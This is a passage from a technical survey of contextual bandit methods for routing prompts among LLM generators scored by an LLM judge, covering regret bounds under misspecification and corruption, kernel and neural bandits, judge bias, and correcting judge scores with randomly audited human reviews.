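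The factor d is unavoidable if the size of the error can depend on which option the learner picks. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* shows that a factor of √d is enough for a fixed list of options if C counts the largest error over all options in each round, picked or not. The algorithm has to choose at random, because otherwise an adversary could predict its choice and corrupt only that option. It is still unknown whether √d is achievable when prompts change from round to round.

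The same paper connects corruption to the gap-adjusted condition. If each error is at most ρ times the loss in that round, then the corruption C is at most ρ times the regret R. Ignoring constants, He and colleagues' bound then becomes R ≤ d√T + dρR. Setting ρ = 1/(2d) gives R ≤ 2d√T. This argument works for any algorithm with a suitable corruption bound, but it tolerates less error than the specialised elimination method.

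An operator rarely knows C in advance. One option, suggested by He and colleagues, is to guess √T, which is 1,000 here. Regret is then of order d√T if C is at most √T, but there is no useful guarantee if C is larger. They also prove that this is the best available trade-off, because any algorithm with regret of order d√T on uncorrupted problems has regret proportional to T on some problem where C is of order √T. Foster and colleagues avoid this limit, without knowing C, by assuming that the errors do not depend on the learner's choices. *Contexts can be Cheap* gives a bound of order d√T + d^{3/2}C for unknown C. At C = 100, the second term is already 51,200.

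A parsing failure occurs when the judge's reply contains no readable number and the program records a 0. If this happens at random on 1% of answers from every generator, each expected score falls to 0.99 of its former value, so scores that were linear stay linear and the ranking doesn't change. Such failures add noise rather than corruption, raising the variance from 0.010 to about 0.016 for a generator that averages 0.8. But if one generator's formatting triggers the failures, the error recurs on the same kinds of prompt and can add to ε. Whether it also reverses the ranking in verified quality is a question about judge bias.

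Corruption better describes temporary failures, such as an outage or a day on the wrong version of the judge. Outages are easy to handle, because the program can detect a missing score and request it again. Unannounced changes to the judge are harder to detect, but the errors they cause may also be smaller. If the judge marks everything 0.05 too low for 10,000 rounds, C is only 500. The regret bound from He and colleagues then grows by 32,000. The bound from Foster and colleagues grows by only 10,000, because it depends on squared errors, so many small errors raise it less than a few large ones with the same total.

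An operator can detect silent changes in the judge by having it rescore the same 100 old answers every day. If the judge's own noise has a variance of 0.006, the difference between two days' averages has a standard error of about 0.011, so a shift of 0.05 would be easy to detect. Multiplying the shift by the number of prompts scored since the last normal check gives a rough estimate of C.

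## Is a richer reward model, or none, better than a linear one?

A learner whose linear model is wrong can switch to a richer class of models, such as one that also uses products of features. This lowers ε, but the learner then needs more scores to estimate the additional weights. Alternatively, it can drop the reward model and learn only the average score of each generator or policy.

### When extra features pay for themselves

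The SquareCB bound shows the trade most directly, because it has the same form for every class of models:

expected judge regret ≤ √( 2KT( Reg_Sq + ε²T ) ).

A richer class has the lower bound if it cuts ε²T by more than it raises Reg_Sq.

In the earlier example of a generator that scores badly only on French requests for code, adding the product of the code and French features removes the error. If the right product isn't known in advance, the learner might include all of them. With 63 features and a constant, that adds 2,016 squares and products of two features, and including terms of degree three adds 43,680 more. The table uses the running example, with ε = 0.02 for the linear model, and assumes that the richer models have no error left, which favors them.

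| Reward model | Weights per generator | Bound per prompt, 1 million prompts | Bound per prompt, 1 billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Linear plus the one right product | 65 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| All products of two features | 2,080 | 0.56 | 0.028 |
| All products of up to three | 45,760 | above 1 | 0.11 |

The model with all products of two features overtakes the linear one only after about 200 million prompts. If the linear model's error were 0.075, as it is for the judge whose scores hit the top of the scale, this would happen after about ten million. According to the guarantees, adding one well-chosen feature helps far more than adding thousands indiscriminately. In practice, a rich model can learn faster than its number of weights suggests if the prompts vary in only a few of the possible directions.

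### PAK-UCB: a kernel regression for each generator

PAK-UCB (per-arm kernelized UCB), which Hu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, uses a very rich class without ever listing its features. It relies on a kernel, a function κ(x, x′) that measures how similar two prompts are and that equals the inner product of two long, possibly infinite, lists of features. Hu and colleagues use two kernels, writing x for a prompt's embedding:

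- the polynomial kernel (1 + γx·x′)³, whose features are all products of up to three numbers in the embedding;
- the radial basis function (RBF) kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), which falls from 1 towards 0 as two prompts move apart, at a rate set by the width ℓ.

Ridge regression needs only these similarities. Suppose generator k has answered n prompts. Let H_k be the n × n matrix of similarities between them, h_k(x) the list of their similarities to a new prompt x, and s_k the list of their scores. With a ridge penalty α,

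predicted score = h_k(x)ᵀ (H_k + αI)⁻¹ s_k,

u_k(x)² = ( κ(x, x) − h_k(x)ᵀ (H_k + αI)⁻¹ h_k(x) ) / α.

If κ is the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) and α = 1, these are exactly LinUCB's prediction and its uncertainty. The rest of the algorithm is also the same, with a multiplier η in place of β, except that a generator with no scores has an infinite upper bound. The learner therefore tries every generator at least once.

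The RBF kernel avoids the failure in the documents example, where LinUCB assigned little uncertainty to generator A on documents even though A had been scored only on questions. With ℓ = 0.2 in units of prompt length, a document's similarity to the longer questions is about 0.00004, so u_A is almost 1, the same as for a generator with no scores. With two generators, the η in Hu and colleagues' experiments is about 3, so A's upper bound on documents is also about 3 and the learner tries A there. The drawback is that the learner has to learn each region of prompts from scratch, because what it learns about questions doesn't help with documents.

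The theory assumes realizability: each generator's expected score is the inner product of the kernel's features with some list of weights of length at most 1. On a bounded set, an RBF kernel can approximate any continuous function, so most of the restriction lies in the limit on length. It implies

|f_k(x) − f_k(x′)| ≤ √( 2 − 2κ(x, x′) ),

which is about ‖x − x′‖/ℓ for nearby prompts. Two prompts 0.01ℓ apart can differ by at most 0.01, so a judge that rounds to multiples of 0.05 still causes errors of about 0.02 at each step, much as it does with a linear model.

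Hu and colleagues prove their regret bound for a variant, Sup-PAK-UCB, which sorts its rounds into stages, as SupLinUCB does, so that the scores within a stage are independent. With high probability its regret is at most of order

√( d_eff·KT ),

up to logarithms and factors of α. (One step of the proof bounds each noise term separately where it needs the sum of their squares, but correcting it leaves the result unchanged.) The effective dimension, d_eff, is roughly the number of directions in the kernel's feature space along which the prompts vary appreciably. Formally, it is the smallest j for which the variation outside the j largest directions is at most jα log T.

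The informal statement of the theorem omits d_eff and gives √(KT), which is only 2,000 in the running example, so a richer reward model appears to add no regret. Even for a linear kernel, d_eff can be 64, which raises the figure to 16,000. With a narrow RBF kernel, new prompts keep adding directions, so d_eff grows with T and regret can grow faster than √T.

### Random Fourier features

Kernel regression becomes slow, because H_k gains a row with every score and solving the regression takes time proportional to n³. Random Fourier features replace the kernel with a short list of random features. The learner draws D random lists of numbers w_1, …, w_D from a distribution that depends on the kernel, and describes each prompt by

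cos(w_1·x), sin(w_1·x), …, cos(w_D·x), sin(w_D·x), all divided by √D.

The inner product of two such lists is the average of cos(w_i·(x − x′)), which approximates κ(x, x′). Ordinary ridge regression on these 2D features can therefore replace the kernel regression. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, this cut the time for 2,000 rounds from about ten minutes to under two. A learner that draws the w_i once and keeps them is running LinUCB on 2D random features.

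A second theorem gives this version the same order of regret, but only if D is large enough. The proof requires the kernel's approximation error in round t to be at most 1/t², and the necessary D grows at least with the inverse square of that error. After 1,000 rounds, this means more than 10¹⁴ random lists. The experiments used D = 200, and further tests with 25 to 100 gave similar results. The fast version therefore seems to work at these values of D, but the theorem doesn't cover them, and keeping D fixed makes the approximation another source of misspecification.

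### What the bounds say when the kernel is wrong too

Sup-PAK-UCB's confidence widths account for noise and the ridge penalty but not for error in the reward model. If realizability fails, the intervals can exclude the true expected score, the algorithm can discard the best generator for a prompt, and the theorem's regret bound no longer applies.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021) supply the missing case in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. A Gaussian process is the Bayesian counterpart of kernel regression and gives the same predictions. Their first algorithm knows ε and widens its confidence bounds accordingly. Its regret is of order

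γ_T√T + ε√γ_T·T,

up to smaller terms. Here γ_T, the maximum information gain, is the largest value of ½ log det(I + H/α) for any T prompts. For a linear kernel it is about (d/2) log(T/d), which gives back d√T + ε√d·T up to logarithms.

The misspecification term scales with ε√γ_T, and γ_T is larger for richer kernels, so a kernel that halves ε lowers the term only if it increases γ_T by less than a factor of four. For an RBF kernel on d features, Srinivas and colleagues showed in 2009 that γ_T is at most of order (log T)^{d+1}. With 64 features and a million prompts, (log T)^{d+1} exceeds 10⁷⁰, so the bound is useless unless the prompts lie close to a much smaller set of directions. Bogunovic and Krause also give a method for unknown ε, and for randomly drawn contexts they use the regret balancing that Pacchiano and colleagues proposed.

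SquareCB does not have this problem. Its misspecification term is ε√(2K)·T for any class of models, and the richness of the class affects the bound only through Reg_Sq. If the reward model is a kernel or a neural network and is expected to be somewhat wrong, exploring by inverse-gap weighting therefore gives a better guarantee than widening confidence bounds, as long as there are few generators.

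### Neural networks

*Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (Atalar, Zhang and Joe-Wong, 2025) chooses an LLM for each step of a task, for instance one to summarize a medical report and another to diagnose the patient from the summary. It trains a separate neural network to predict the score for each pair of subtask and LLM, then subtracts a weighted estimate of the price from that score.

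The algorithm computes the uncertainty u(x) with the same formula as LinUCB, using g(x)/√m as the features of prompt x. Here g(x) is the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, and m is the network's width. The theory behind this concerns very wide networks, whose derivatives barely change during training. These networks therefore behave like a kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

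For a single subtask, the regret bound is of order d_eff√T, where d_eff is the effective dimension of the tangent kernel. Realizability now means that the true expected score belongs to this kernel's class of functions, with weights of bounded length. If it does not, the theorem no longer applies, as with PAK-UCB. The tangent kernel is a kernel like any other, so if a learner widened its confidence bounds for a known ε, its regret bound would again include a term proportional to T.

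Even when realizability holds, a real network differs from its idealized version. Atalar and colleagues account for this by adding an error of order m^{−1/6} to each prediction, where m is the network's width. Keeping the total error below √T over T = 10⁶ rounds would require a width of about 10¹⁸, ignoring constants. The proof does not cover practical networks, which are far narrower and adapt their features as they train, though this may well help them.

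### Learning without a reward model

The simplest alternative is to ignore the prompt, keep one average per generator, and use any ordinary bandit algorithm. EXP3, for example, has expected regret of at most 2√(KT log K) against the best single generator, or about 4,700 over a million prompts with four generators. This bound has no ε because the algorithm doesn't predict scores from prompts.

*Cost-Effective Online Multi-LLM Selection with Versatile Reward Models* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach to choosing a set of LLMs under a budget. Each LLM has one unknown average reward, μ_k, for all queries. Depending on the task, the set's reward is the chance that at least one member succeeds (1 − Π(1 − μ_k)), the sum of the averages (Σμ_k), or the chance that all succeed (Πμ_k). The benchmark is the best single set of LLMs to use for every query. Finding that set can be computationally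 hard, so the analysis uses α-approximate regret, which compares the learner's reward with a fraction α of the best set's reward.

A more ambitious alternative fixes a class of policies in advance and tries to do as well as the best of them. EXP4, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published with EXP3 in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), works like this:

1. Give each of the N policies the same weight.
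2. When a prompt arrives, let every policy name a generator, and draw one with probability equal to the total weight behind it.
3. Charge the policies that named the drawn generator a loss of (1 − score)/probability, and charge the others nothing.
4. Shrink each policy's weight exponentially in its loss, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

Its expected regret against the best policy in the class is at most √(2KT log N). If the learner sorts prompts into ten kinds and includes every rule that assigns one of four generators to each kind, the class has about a million policies and the bound is 10,500.

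The class could also contain every policy that ranks generators by a linear formula. If each of the formula's 256 coefficients can take 2,000 values, the regret bound is about 125,000. Apart from rounding of the coefficients, the best such policy loses at most about 2ε per prompt compared with the best possible policy, with no factor of √K or √d. But EXP4 would have to store a weight for each policy, about 10⁸⁴⁵ in total. Langford and Zhang's 2007 algorithm avoids storing these weights by training a classifier on randomly explored rounds, but its regret is higher, of order T^{2/3}.

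### Why a smaller regret can be worse

These bounds use weaker comparators than judge regret does. To turn a context-free bound into judge regret, one has to add what the best single generator itself loses:

judge regret = regret against the best single generator + Σ_t [ max_k f_k(x_t) − f_{k°}(x_t) ],

where k° is that single generator. With an EXP4 bound, the best policy in the class takes its place.

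In the example with an even mix of two programming tasks, a learner that settles on Gemini's rival has zero regret against the best single model, but its pass rate is 2.9 percentage points below that of a perfect router. A second learner, whose pass rate is one percentage point below the router's, has a judge regret of 10,000 over a million tasks. The second learner solves 19,000 more tasks than the first, even though its regret is higher when each learner is measured against its own comparator.

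The richer method doesn't always have the better guarantee, however, even when everything is in the same units. In Taberner-Miller's test, where routing could gain at most 0.031 per prompt, a context-free learner's judge regret over a million prompts is at most about 36,000, while SquareCB's guarantee with a linear model is 142,000. More prompts don't reverse this, because misspecification alone keeps SquareCB's guarantee above 0.056 per prompt. If routing could gain 0.083, SquareCB would have the better guarantee after about five million prompts. An operator should therefore estimate how much routing could gain before choosing a reward model.

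Comparators for tasks with several steps differ in similar ways. Poon and colleagues let the learner try up to four LLMs on a query and measure "myopic regret", which compares the LLM chosen at each step with the best one for the current prompt, including any failed answers so far. A poor first choice therefore adds no regret at later steps, even if it makes the query harder to answer correctly.

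Atalar and colleagues measure regret against a stronger benchmark, the best whole sequence of LLMs, but their algorithm chooses for one subtask at a time. Suppose one summarizer scores 0.90 and leads to a diagnosis worth 0.30, while another scores 0.85 and leads to one worth 0.80. Even with perfect predictions and equal prices, the algorithm picks the first and loses 0.45 in total on every patient. Their bound against the best sequence therefore needs some condition that rules out such cases. This problem doesn't arise in the routing problem here, which has a single subtask.

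### What the experiments compared

Few experiments on these methods use an LLM judge's score as the whole reward.

| Study | What the learner chooses | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, images | An image generator | CLIPScore, a similarity between embeddings of text and image |
| Hu and colleagues, LLMs | An LLM | Passing tests, or solving a puzzle |
| Atalar and colleagues, medical | An LLM for each subtask | An LLM for summaries, the patient's record for diagnoses |
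| Poon and colleagues | An LLM, up to four times per query | The answer key on one benchmark; an LLM that compares answers with the key on three |
| Cho and colleagues | A way to rewrite a question | 60% an LLM's label, 40% similarity to a reference answer |
| *When Do We Need LLMs?* | A recommendation or a label | An LLM's score in one test, formulas or correct labels in the rest |

Hu and colleagues tested PAK-UCB on mixtures of two kinds of image prompt, such as captions about trains and captions about baseball bats, and averaged the results over 20 runs. UniDiffuser scored 35.29 on trains and 32.51 on baseball bats, while PixArt-α scored 34.25 and 34.30. If both kinds are equally common, using the better model for each scores 0.52 points out of 100 higher on average than always using PixArt-α, the better single model. For two other pairs, the possible gains are 0.21 and 0.80. PAK-UCB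 with the polynomial kernel did better than always using the best single model, so it captured some of these small gains.

The gains with LLMs can be larger. On Python completion, Gemini-2.5-Flash passed 55.91% of tests and Qwen-Plus passed 13.84%, but on translation from C++ to Java, Gemini passed 24.39% and Qwen passed 40.91%. Choosing by task would gain 8.3 percentage points over always using Gemini. The version with random Fourier features learned to send each kind of task to the better model. This was easy to learn, because the prompts' embeddings came from one model for completion and another for translation, so they probably revealed the task.

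These experiments are weak evidence that a kernel beats a linear model. Hu and colleagues' LinUCB baseline uses one set of weights for all generators, and its input is the prompt's embedding with a marker for the generator appended. Each generator therefore only adds a fixed amount to the predicted score, so the model ranks the generators the same way for every prompt and can't learn to route, however much data it has. The fair baseline is PAK-UCB with a linear kernel, which gives each generator its own linear model, but Hu and colleagues show its results only as curves in an appendix. When there are two clearly different kinds of prompt, separate linear models should also do well.

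**Neural bandits.** On medical reports, Atalar and colleagues' algorithm got 7.2% more net reward, after subtracting weighted costs, than the best baseline, a bandit with one network per subtask. On telecommunications questions, it got 7.27% more than the best baseline, which chose at random. The other learning algorithms did no better than chance on those questions, which suggests that the ranking depended heavily on price or that the LLMs were hard to tell apart.

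Poon and colleagues' LinUCB answered 71.99% of queries correctly on average, compared with 50.85% for the best single LLM, but it had up to four attempts per query and stopped when the grader accepted an answer. On its first attempt it scored 47.89%, below the best single LLM. A variant that puts strong LLMs first scored 71.10% on the first attempt, including 60.42% on problems from a mathematics competition. Routing alone is unlikely to explain the 60.42%, because the six LLMs' individual scores on those problems add up to only 60%, and a perfect router would reach that total only if no two LLMs solved the same problem.

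Cho and colleagues' study is the most direct test of whether context helps, although its arms are rewriting methods rather than generators. It covers 16 question-answering scenarios with about 1,050 queries each.

| Method | Uses the question's features | Average accuracy | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Yes | 76.6% | 136 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 76.3% | 136 |
| EXP3 | No | 75.6% | 157 |
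| Linear EXP3 | Yes | 72.7% | 174 |
| Thompson sampling | No | 72.2% | 200 |
| No rewriting | No | 68.1% | 226 |

Thompson sampling, which draws weights at random from their current probability distribution and picks the arm that scores best with them, gains 4.4 percentage points from using the features. But the best contextual learner beats the best context-free one by only one point, and EXP3 gets worse when it uses the features. Cho and colleagues write in their abstract that all contextual bandits outperformed the others on every dataset, but their results contradict this.

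The comparisons among the bandits are more trustworthy than their large gains over fixed rewriting methods. Picking the best fixed method for each scenario in hindsight gives an average of 68.9%, while EXP3 scored 75.6%. But EXP3 chooses a method without using the question, so it can't systematically beat the best fixed method on randomly ordered questions. The fixed methods and the bandits must therefore have differed in something besides the choice of method.

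One test in *When Do We Need LLMs?* comes closest to the setting here. The learner reads a film's synopsis and chooses to play it, recommend it or leave it out. Its whole reward is an LLM's score of that choice, under a rule that favors comedies. Over five runs, average regret was 43.2 for LinUCB, 65.6 for a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, and 130.4 for random choice. The Gaussian process, the richer model, was clearly worse than LinUCB, since their standard deviations were only about 8 and 7. A method that asks an LLM to predict the reward of every option had an average regret of 35.6, but five runs are too few to be sure that it beats LinUCB.

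The same study varied the number of features on tasks that reward the learner for correctly labeling a customer's complaint or a question. It used embeddings whose first few numbers work as a coarser embedding. With 2 to 16 numbers, LinUCB learned fast but stopped improving at a low accuracy. With larger embeddings, up to 768 numbers, it learned more slowly but reached a higher accuracy. A larger embedding therefore reduces misspecification but takes longer to learn from.

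Based on this, the study recommends using an LLM to predict a bandit's rewards if the reward clearly requires judgement about meaning. If that is uncertain, the study recommends running LinUCB with embeddings of several sizes, and keeping LinUCB if a small or medium size already comes close to the LLM's accuracy.

The first half of the rule is doubtful for a router, because the router's arms are themselves LLMs. Predicting four generators' scores with five LLM calls each would take 20 calls per prompt. Sending the prompt to all four generators and having the judge score every answer takes eight calls, and gives actual scores instead of predictions. The second half applies well to a router, since an operator can replay the same sample of fully scored prompts with 16, 64 and 256 features and see which size gives the lowest regret over the number of prompts the service expects.

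## Does low regret on the judge's scores mean better answers?

All the regret bounds so far are in terms of the judge's scores, so a learner can have low regret and still send most prompts to the worse generator. How much answer quality it loses depends on whether the judge's errors favor some generators over others.

### From judge regret to quality regret

Let j_t be the generator with the highest verified quality on prompt x_t, and k_t the one the learner chooses. Verified quality is the expected judge score minus the judge's bias, so

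q_{j_t}(x_t) − q_{k_t}(x_t) = f_{j_t}(x_t) − f_{k_t}(x_t) + b_{k_t}(x_t) − b_{j_t}(x_t).

No generator's expected judge score exceeds the highest one, so replacing f_{j_t} with that maximum and summing over rounds gives

quality regret ≤ judge regret + Σ_t [ b_{k_t}(x_t) − b_{j_t}(x_t) ].

Bias that all generators share cancels out. The judge can add 0.10 to every score, or subtract 0.20 from every score on hard prompts, without changing the gap between quality regret and judge regret. That gap depends only on differences in bias between generators on the same prompt. If those differences never exceed D, quality regret over T prompts is at most judge regret plus DT.

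Suppose two generators have the following averages on every prompt:

| | Verified quality | Expected judge score | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| Generator B | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

In this example, a better bandit algorithm produces worse answers. A learner that always chooses A has no judge regret, but it loses 0.05 of quality per prompt, or 50,000 over a million prompts. (The inequality allows a loss of 0.07 per prompt, which is higher by the 0.02 by which A's judge score exceeds B's.) A learner that chose at random would have a judge regret of 10,000 but a quality regret of only 25,000.

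A reward model that predicts the judge's scores more accurately can also lead to worse answers. In the earlier example of French requests for code, experts rate a generator 0.80, the judge gives it 0.72 on average, and the linear formula predicts 0.74. Suppose a second generator's quality, judge score and predicted score are all 0.73 on those prompts. With the linear formula, the learner picks the first generator, which is better. Adding the right product of features corrects the first generator's predicted score to 0.72, so the learner switches to the second and loses 0.07 of quality on each such prompt.

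Judge bias does the most harm among generators with similar scores. In Taberner-Miller's test, a difference in bias of just over 0.009 would be enough to reverse the order of the top two models.

### Can judges rank answers to the same prompt?

People often validate a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings over many prompts. Part of that correlation comes from agreement about which prompts are hard, which does not help to choose between generators. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) separates this part from the rest. It uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference ratings that came with the data.

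The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's averages. Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. The judge used only about 20 different values, so two thirds of the pairs of answers were tied.

A router could do better than this because it compares expected scores estimated from many prompts. Accidental ties and noise partly average out across prompts, but recurring errors do not. Two of the four answers also came from the same model with the same instructions, so some of the possible improvement came from chance differences between two attempts, which no router could predict.

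Judges also differ a great deal. Landesberg compared five of them on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

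The reference ratings are only a proxy for quality, as Landesberg notes, so part of a judge's advantage may come from favoring the same kinds of answers that get high reference ratings.

The choice of test answers can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 67%, though it was no better at telling the other four answers apart. An operator should therefore test a judge on answers from the generators it will actually choose among.

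Rescaling the scores does not help either. Landesberg fitted increasing functions that brought each judge's scores closer to the reference ratings. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the share of the possible improvement achieved (−0.3 percentage points), because an increasing function leaves the order of the answers almost unchanged. An adjustment must differ between generators to correct a router's choices.

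In one test on 7,000 pairs of answers, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly achieved 61% of the possible improvement, while scoring them separately achieved 21%. Direct comparison also reduced ties from 60% of pairs to 4%. But when Landesberg had judges choose among four answers on a fixed token budget, direct comparisons did worse than scores.

### More candidates, more chances to be wrong

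Adding generators to the pool gives the learner more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to find one that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge scores most generators correctly, and their true qualities are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. One generator in a hundred has a true quality of 0.3, but the judge gives it 1.0 because of its style. The table shows the average result for a learner with no regret on the judge's scores.

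| Candidates | Judge score of the chosen generator | Quality of the chosen generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

A pool of six candidates probably contains a good generator and no overrated one. A pool of 100 contains an overrated one 63% of the time, and the learner then always chooses it. The judge's scores rise throughout, so they don't show that quality has started to fall.

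Halder and Pehlevan (2026) analyze a similar effect in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their sampler generates k answers to one prompt and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favors them, and at zero it always picks the highest-scoring answer. Mild selection helps if answers with higher scores tend to have smaller errors. Strong selection can magnify the judge's mistakes and make results worse if the answers with the largest errors also tend to have unusually extreme scores.

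In Halder and Pehlevan's mathematical model, when the judge has the wrong preferences, k has a finite best value, and more answers than that make the result worse. They found the same qualitative pattern when Llama-3-8B solved grade-school mathematics problems and Mistral-7B scored the solutions. Both models are small and old, so the experiment is little help in choosing k for a current judge. In general, optimising for a judge's score can raise the score without raising quality.

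### Why more judge scores do not help

Ao and colleagues prove that if the judge's bias can take any form, no number of judge scores is enough to find the option with the highest average quality. Their proof uses two options that each score 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

| | Quality when the judge gives 0 | Quality when the judge gives 1 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better option | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
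| Worse option | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In one case the first option is better, and in the other the second is. The judge's scores follow the same distribution in both cases, so any method that uses only those scores picks the first option with the same probability p in both. Its chance of error is 1 − p in one case and p in the other. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so the method's worst-case error is no lower than that of a coin toss.

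The same example gives a lower bound on quality regret. Whatever share of rounds a learner gives to the first option, its losses in the two cases add up to 0.2 per round, so in at least one case it loses an average of at least 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million prompts.

If the operator knew that the two biases differed by less than some D, the theorem would not apply, and a difference in average judge scores larger than D would show which option was better. But the operator would have to get D from something other than the judge's scores.

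### Auditing a random share of the answers

Ao and colleagues' remedy is to have people review some of the answers. They call each review an audit and treat its result as the answer's true quality. An audit costs perhaps 20 times as much as a judge score, so the operator has to decide which answers to audit and how to use the results.

Averaging the audited answers can favor the worse option when high-scoring answers are audited more often. Suppose reviewers audit every answer that scores above 0.5 and a random 10% of the rest, and that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For option 1, quality equals the judge's score, so its true average is 0.5. For option 2, quality is 1 when the score is at most 0.5, and 1 minus the score otherwise, so its true average is 0.625. The audited answers average 0.70 for option 1 and 0.32 for option 2. More audits under the same rule would only make the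 operator more confident in option 1, even though it is worse.

The remedy is to give audited answers more weight when they were unlikely to be audited. If s is the judge's score, y the reviewer's, and π the probability of an audit, then

corrected score = s + (y − s)/π if someone audits the answer, and s otherwise.

Suppose an answer has a judge score of 0.9 and a true quality of 0.7, and the audit probability is 10%. Its corrected score is 0.9 without an audit and 0.9 − 0.2/0.1 = −1.1 with one. Their average, weighted 90% and 10%, is 0.7, the true quality. This method is called inverse-propensity weighting.

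The audit probability may depend on the prompt, the generator and the judge's score, but not on what the reviewer would say. The operator must record this probability for every answer and always keep it above some minimum p. If nobody audits the answers to French requests for code, the judge's bias on them stays unknown. Ao and colleagues recommend a minimum rate for each segment of the traffic, such as each language or type of customer, because an operator can meet an overall rate while leaving a segment unreviewed.

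With this correction, a bad judge makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. Suppose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the judge typically differs from the reviewer by 0.1, and the audit rate is 10%. Then 2,600 judge scores with 260 audits give as precise an estimate as 800 audits alone. If the judge typically differed by 0.2, its scores would add nothing to the 260 audits. Ao and colleagues also let the operator replace s with a prediction fitted to earlier audits, which corrects for a judge that is too lenient by a constant amount.

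Other work on evaluation reaches similar conclusions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that correcting a judge requires human labels, and shows when the corrected estimate is more precise than human review alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues against the common practice of discarding human ratings after using them to validate a judge. It combines them with the judge's ratings and calculates how many of each a study needs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with deliberately damaged judges, including some whose signal was reversed on about 8% of cases. The intervals stayed valid, and the method still needed the fewest human labels of the methods compared.

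### Knowing when to stop

An operator who checks the estimates after every answer and stops when one option looks best will be wrong too often if it uses ordinary confidence intervals. Ao and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain the true value at every moment at once, with probability 1 − δ. Their algorithm, PP-LUCB, works like this:

1. Evaluate every option once.
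2. Find the leader, which has the highest corrected average, and the challenger, which has the highest upper bound among the others.
3. Evaluate both on new prompts, and audit each answer with a recorded probability of at least p.
4. Occasionally evaluate all the options again.
5. Stop when the leader's lower bound is above every other option's upper bound.

If one option is truly best, the algorithm eventually stops, and it picks the right one with probability at least 1 − δ.

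This guarantee can require hundreds of thousands of audits. A single audit can change a corrected score by up to 1/p, and the intervals allow for the worst case. With four generators, δ = 0.05 and a 10% audit rate, separating two generators that differ by 0.05 takes about seven million answers from each, about 700,000 of them audited. In the earlier example, 260 audits of each generator would give the difference a standard error of about 0.01, but that assumes the operator chose the number of audits in advance.

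A simulation in the November 2026 version of the paper confirms that the intervals are wide. With four options and a minimum audit rate of 5%, none of 1,000 runs had stopped after 2,000 rounds, and the average interval was still 11 points wide, for a quantity between 0 and 1. The option that looked best at that point was on average only 0.013 worse than the true best, so the algorithm's choice was often good long before the algorithm could prove that it was.

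### What the audit experiments found

The March 2026 version of Ao and colleagues' paper reports more encouraging results that are not in the November version. In one simulation, selection by judge scores alone never found the best option. In another, the options were 0.1 apart, a judge score cost 1, and an audit cost 20. PP-LUCB's average cost was 1,552 with uniform auditing and 809 when it audited more where the judge was less reliable. The November version's confidence intervals could not separate such options within 809 rounds, even if people reviewed every answer, so the March runs must have used narrower intervals.

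The best audit probability for each kind of prompt is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on it. If the squared error is five times as large on one kind of prompt as on another, the audit rate there should be √5 (about 2.2) times as high. In a test with two such kinds of prompt, this saved 21% of the cost when the algorithm knew the errors in advance, but only 8% when it had to learn them.

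The March version also has three tests on text:

- **Support tickets.** PP-LUCB found the best of three combinations of model and instructions in all 40 runs, with a 10% audit rate. All three were about equally accurate, however. They differed mainly because the quality measure subtracted a penalty for long output, which a program can count without a judge or a reviewer.
- **Ticket handling.** Six designs combined a rule for ordering tickets, a set of instructions and a model. PP-LUCB chose one of the two tied best designs in 75% of runs with a 6% audit rate, and in 85% with a 50% rate. A random choice would succeed 33% of the time.
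- **General conversation.** On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn dialogues, PP-LUCB identified GPT-4 as the best of six models in only 32% of 40 runs, compared with 17% for a random guess.

The November version returns to MT-Bench with a different method, which uses judge scores to decide which human judgements to buy. This cost 3% less than the same method without a judge. A second rule based on judge scores cost more than either.

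Comparing generators takes far fewer audits when each audit can grade several of them. The November version tests this on 385 questions from bank customers, where the task is to identify what the customer wants. One human label shows which of four combinations of model and instructions got the question right. All four gave the same response to 338 of the questions, so labels for those questions couldn't affect the comparison. Finding a combination within one percentage point of the best took an average of 222 labels with random sampling, but 28 when the algorithm sampled only questions on which the responses differed. Choosing more carefully among those questions reduced the average to 24.

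This saving doesn't apply to most routing, because two generators rarely write the same long answer, and a reviewer's opinion of one answer can't be used to grade another. The operator also has to run every generator on the same prompts.

### Judge scores alongside true rewards

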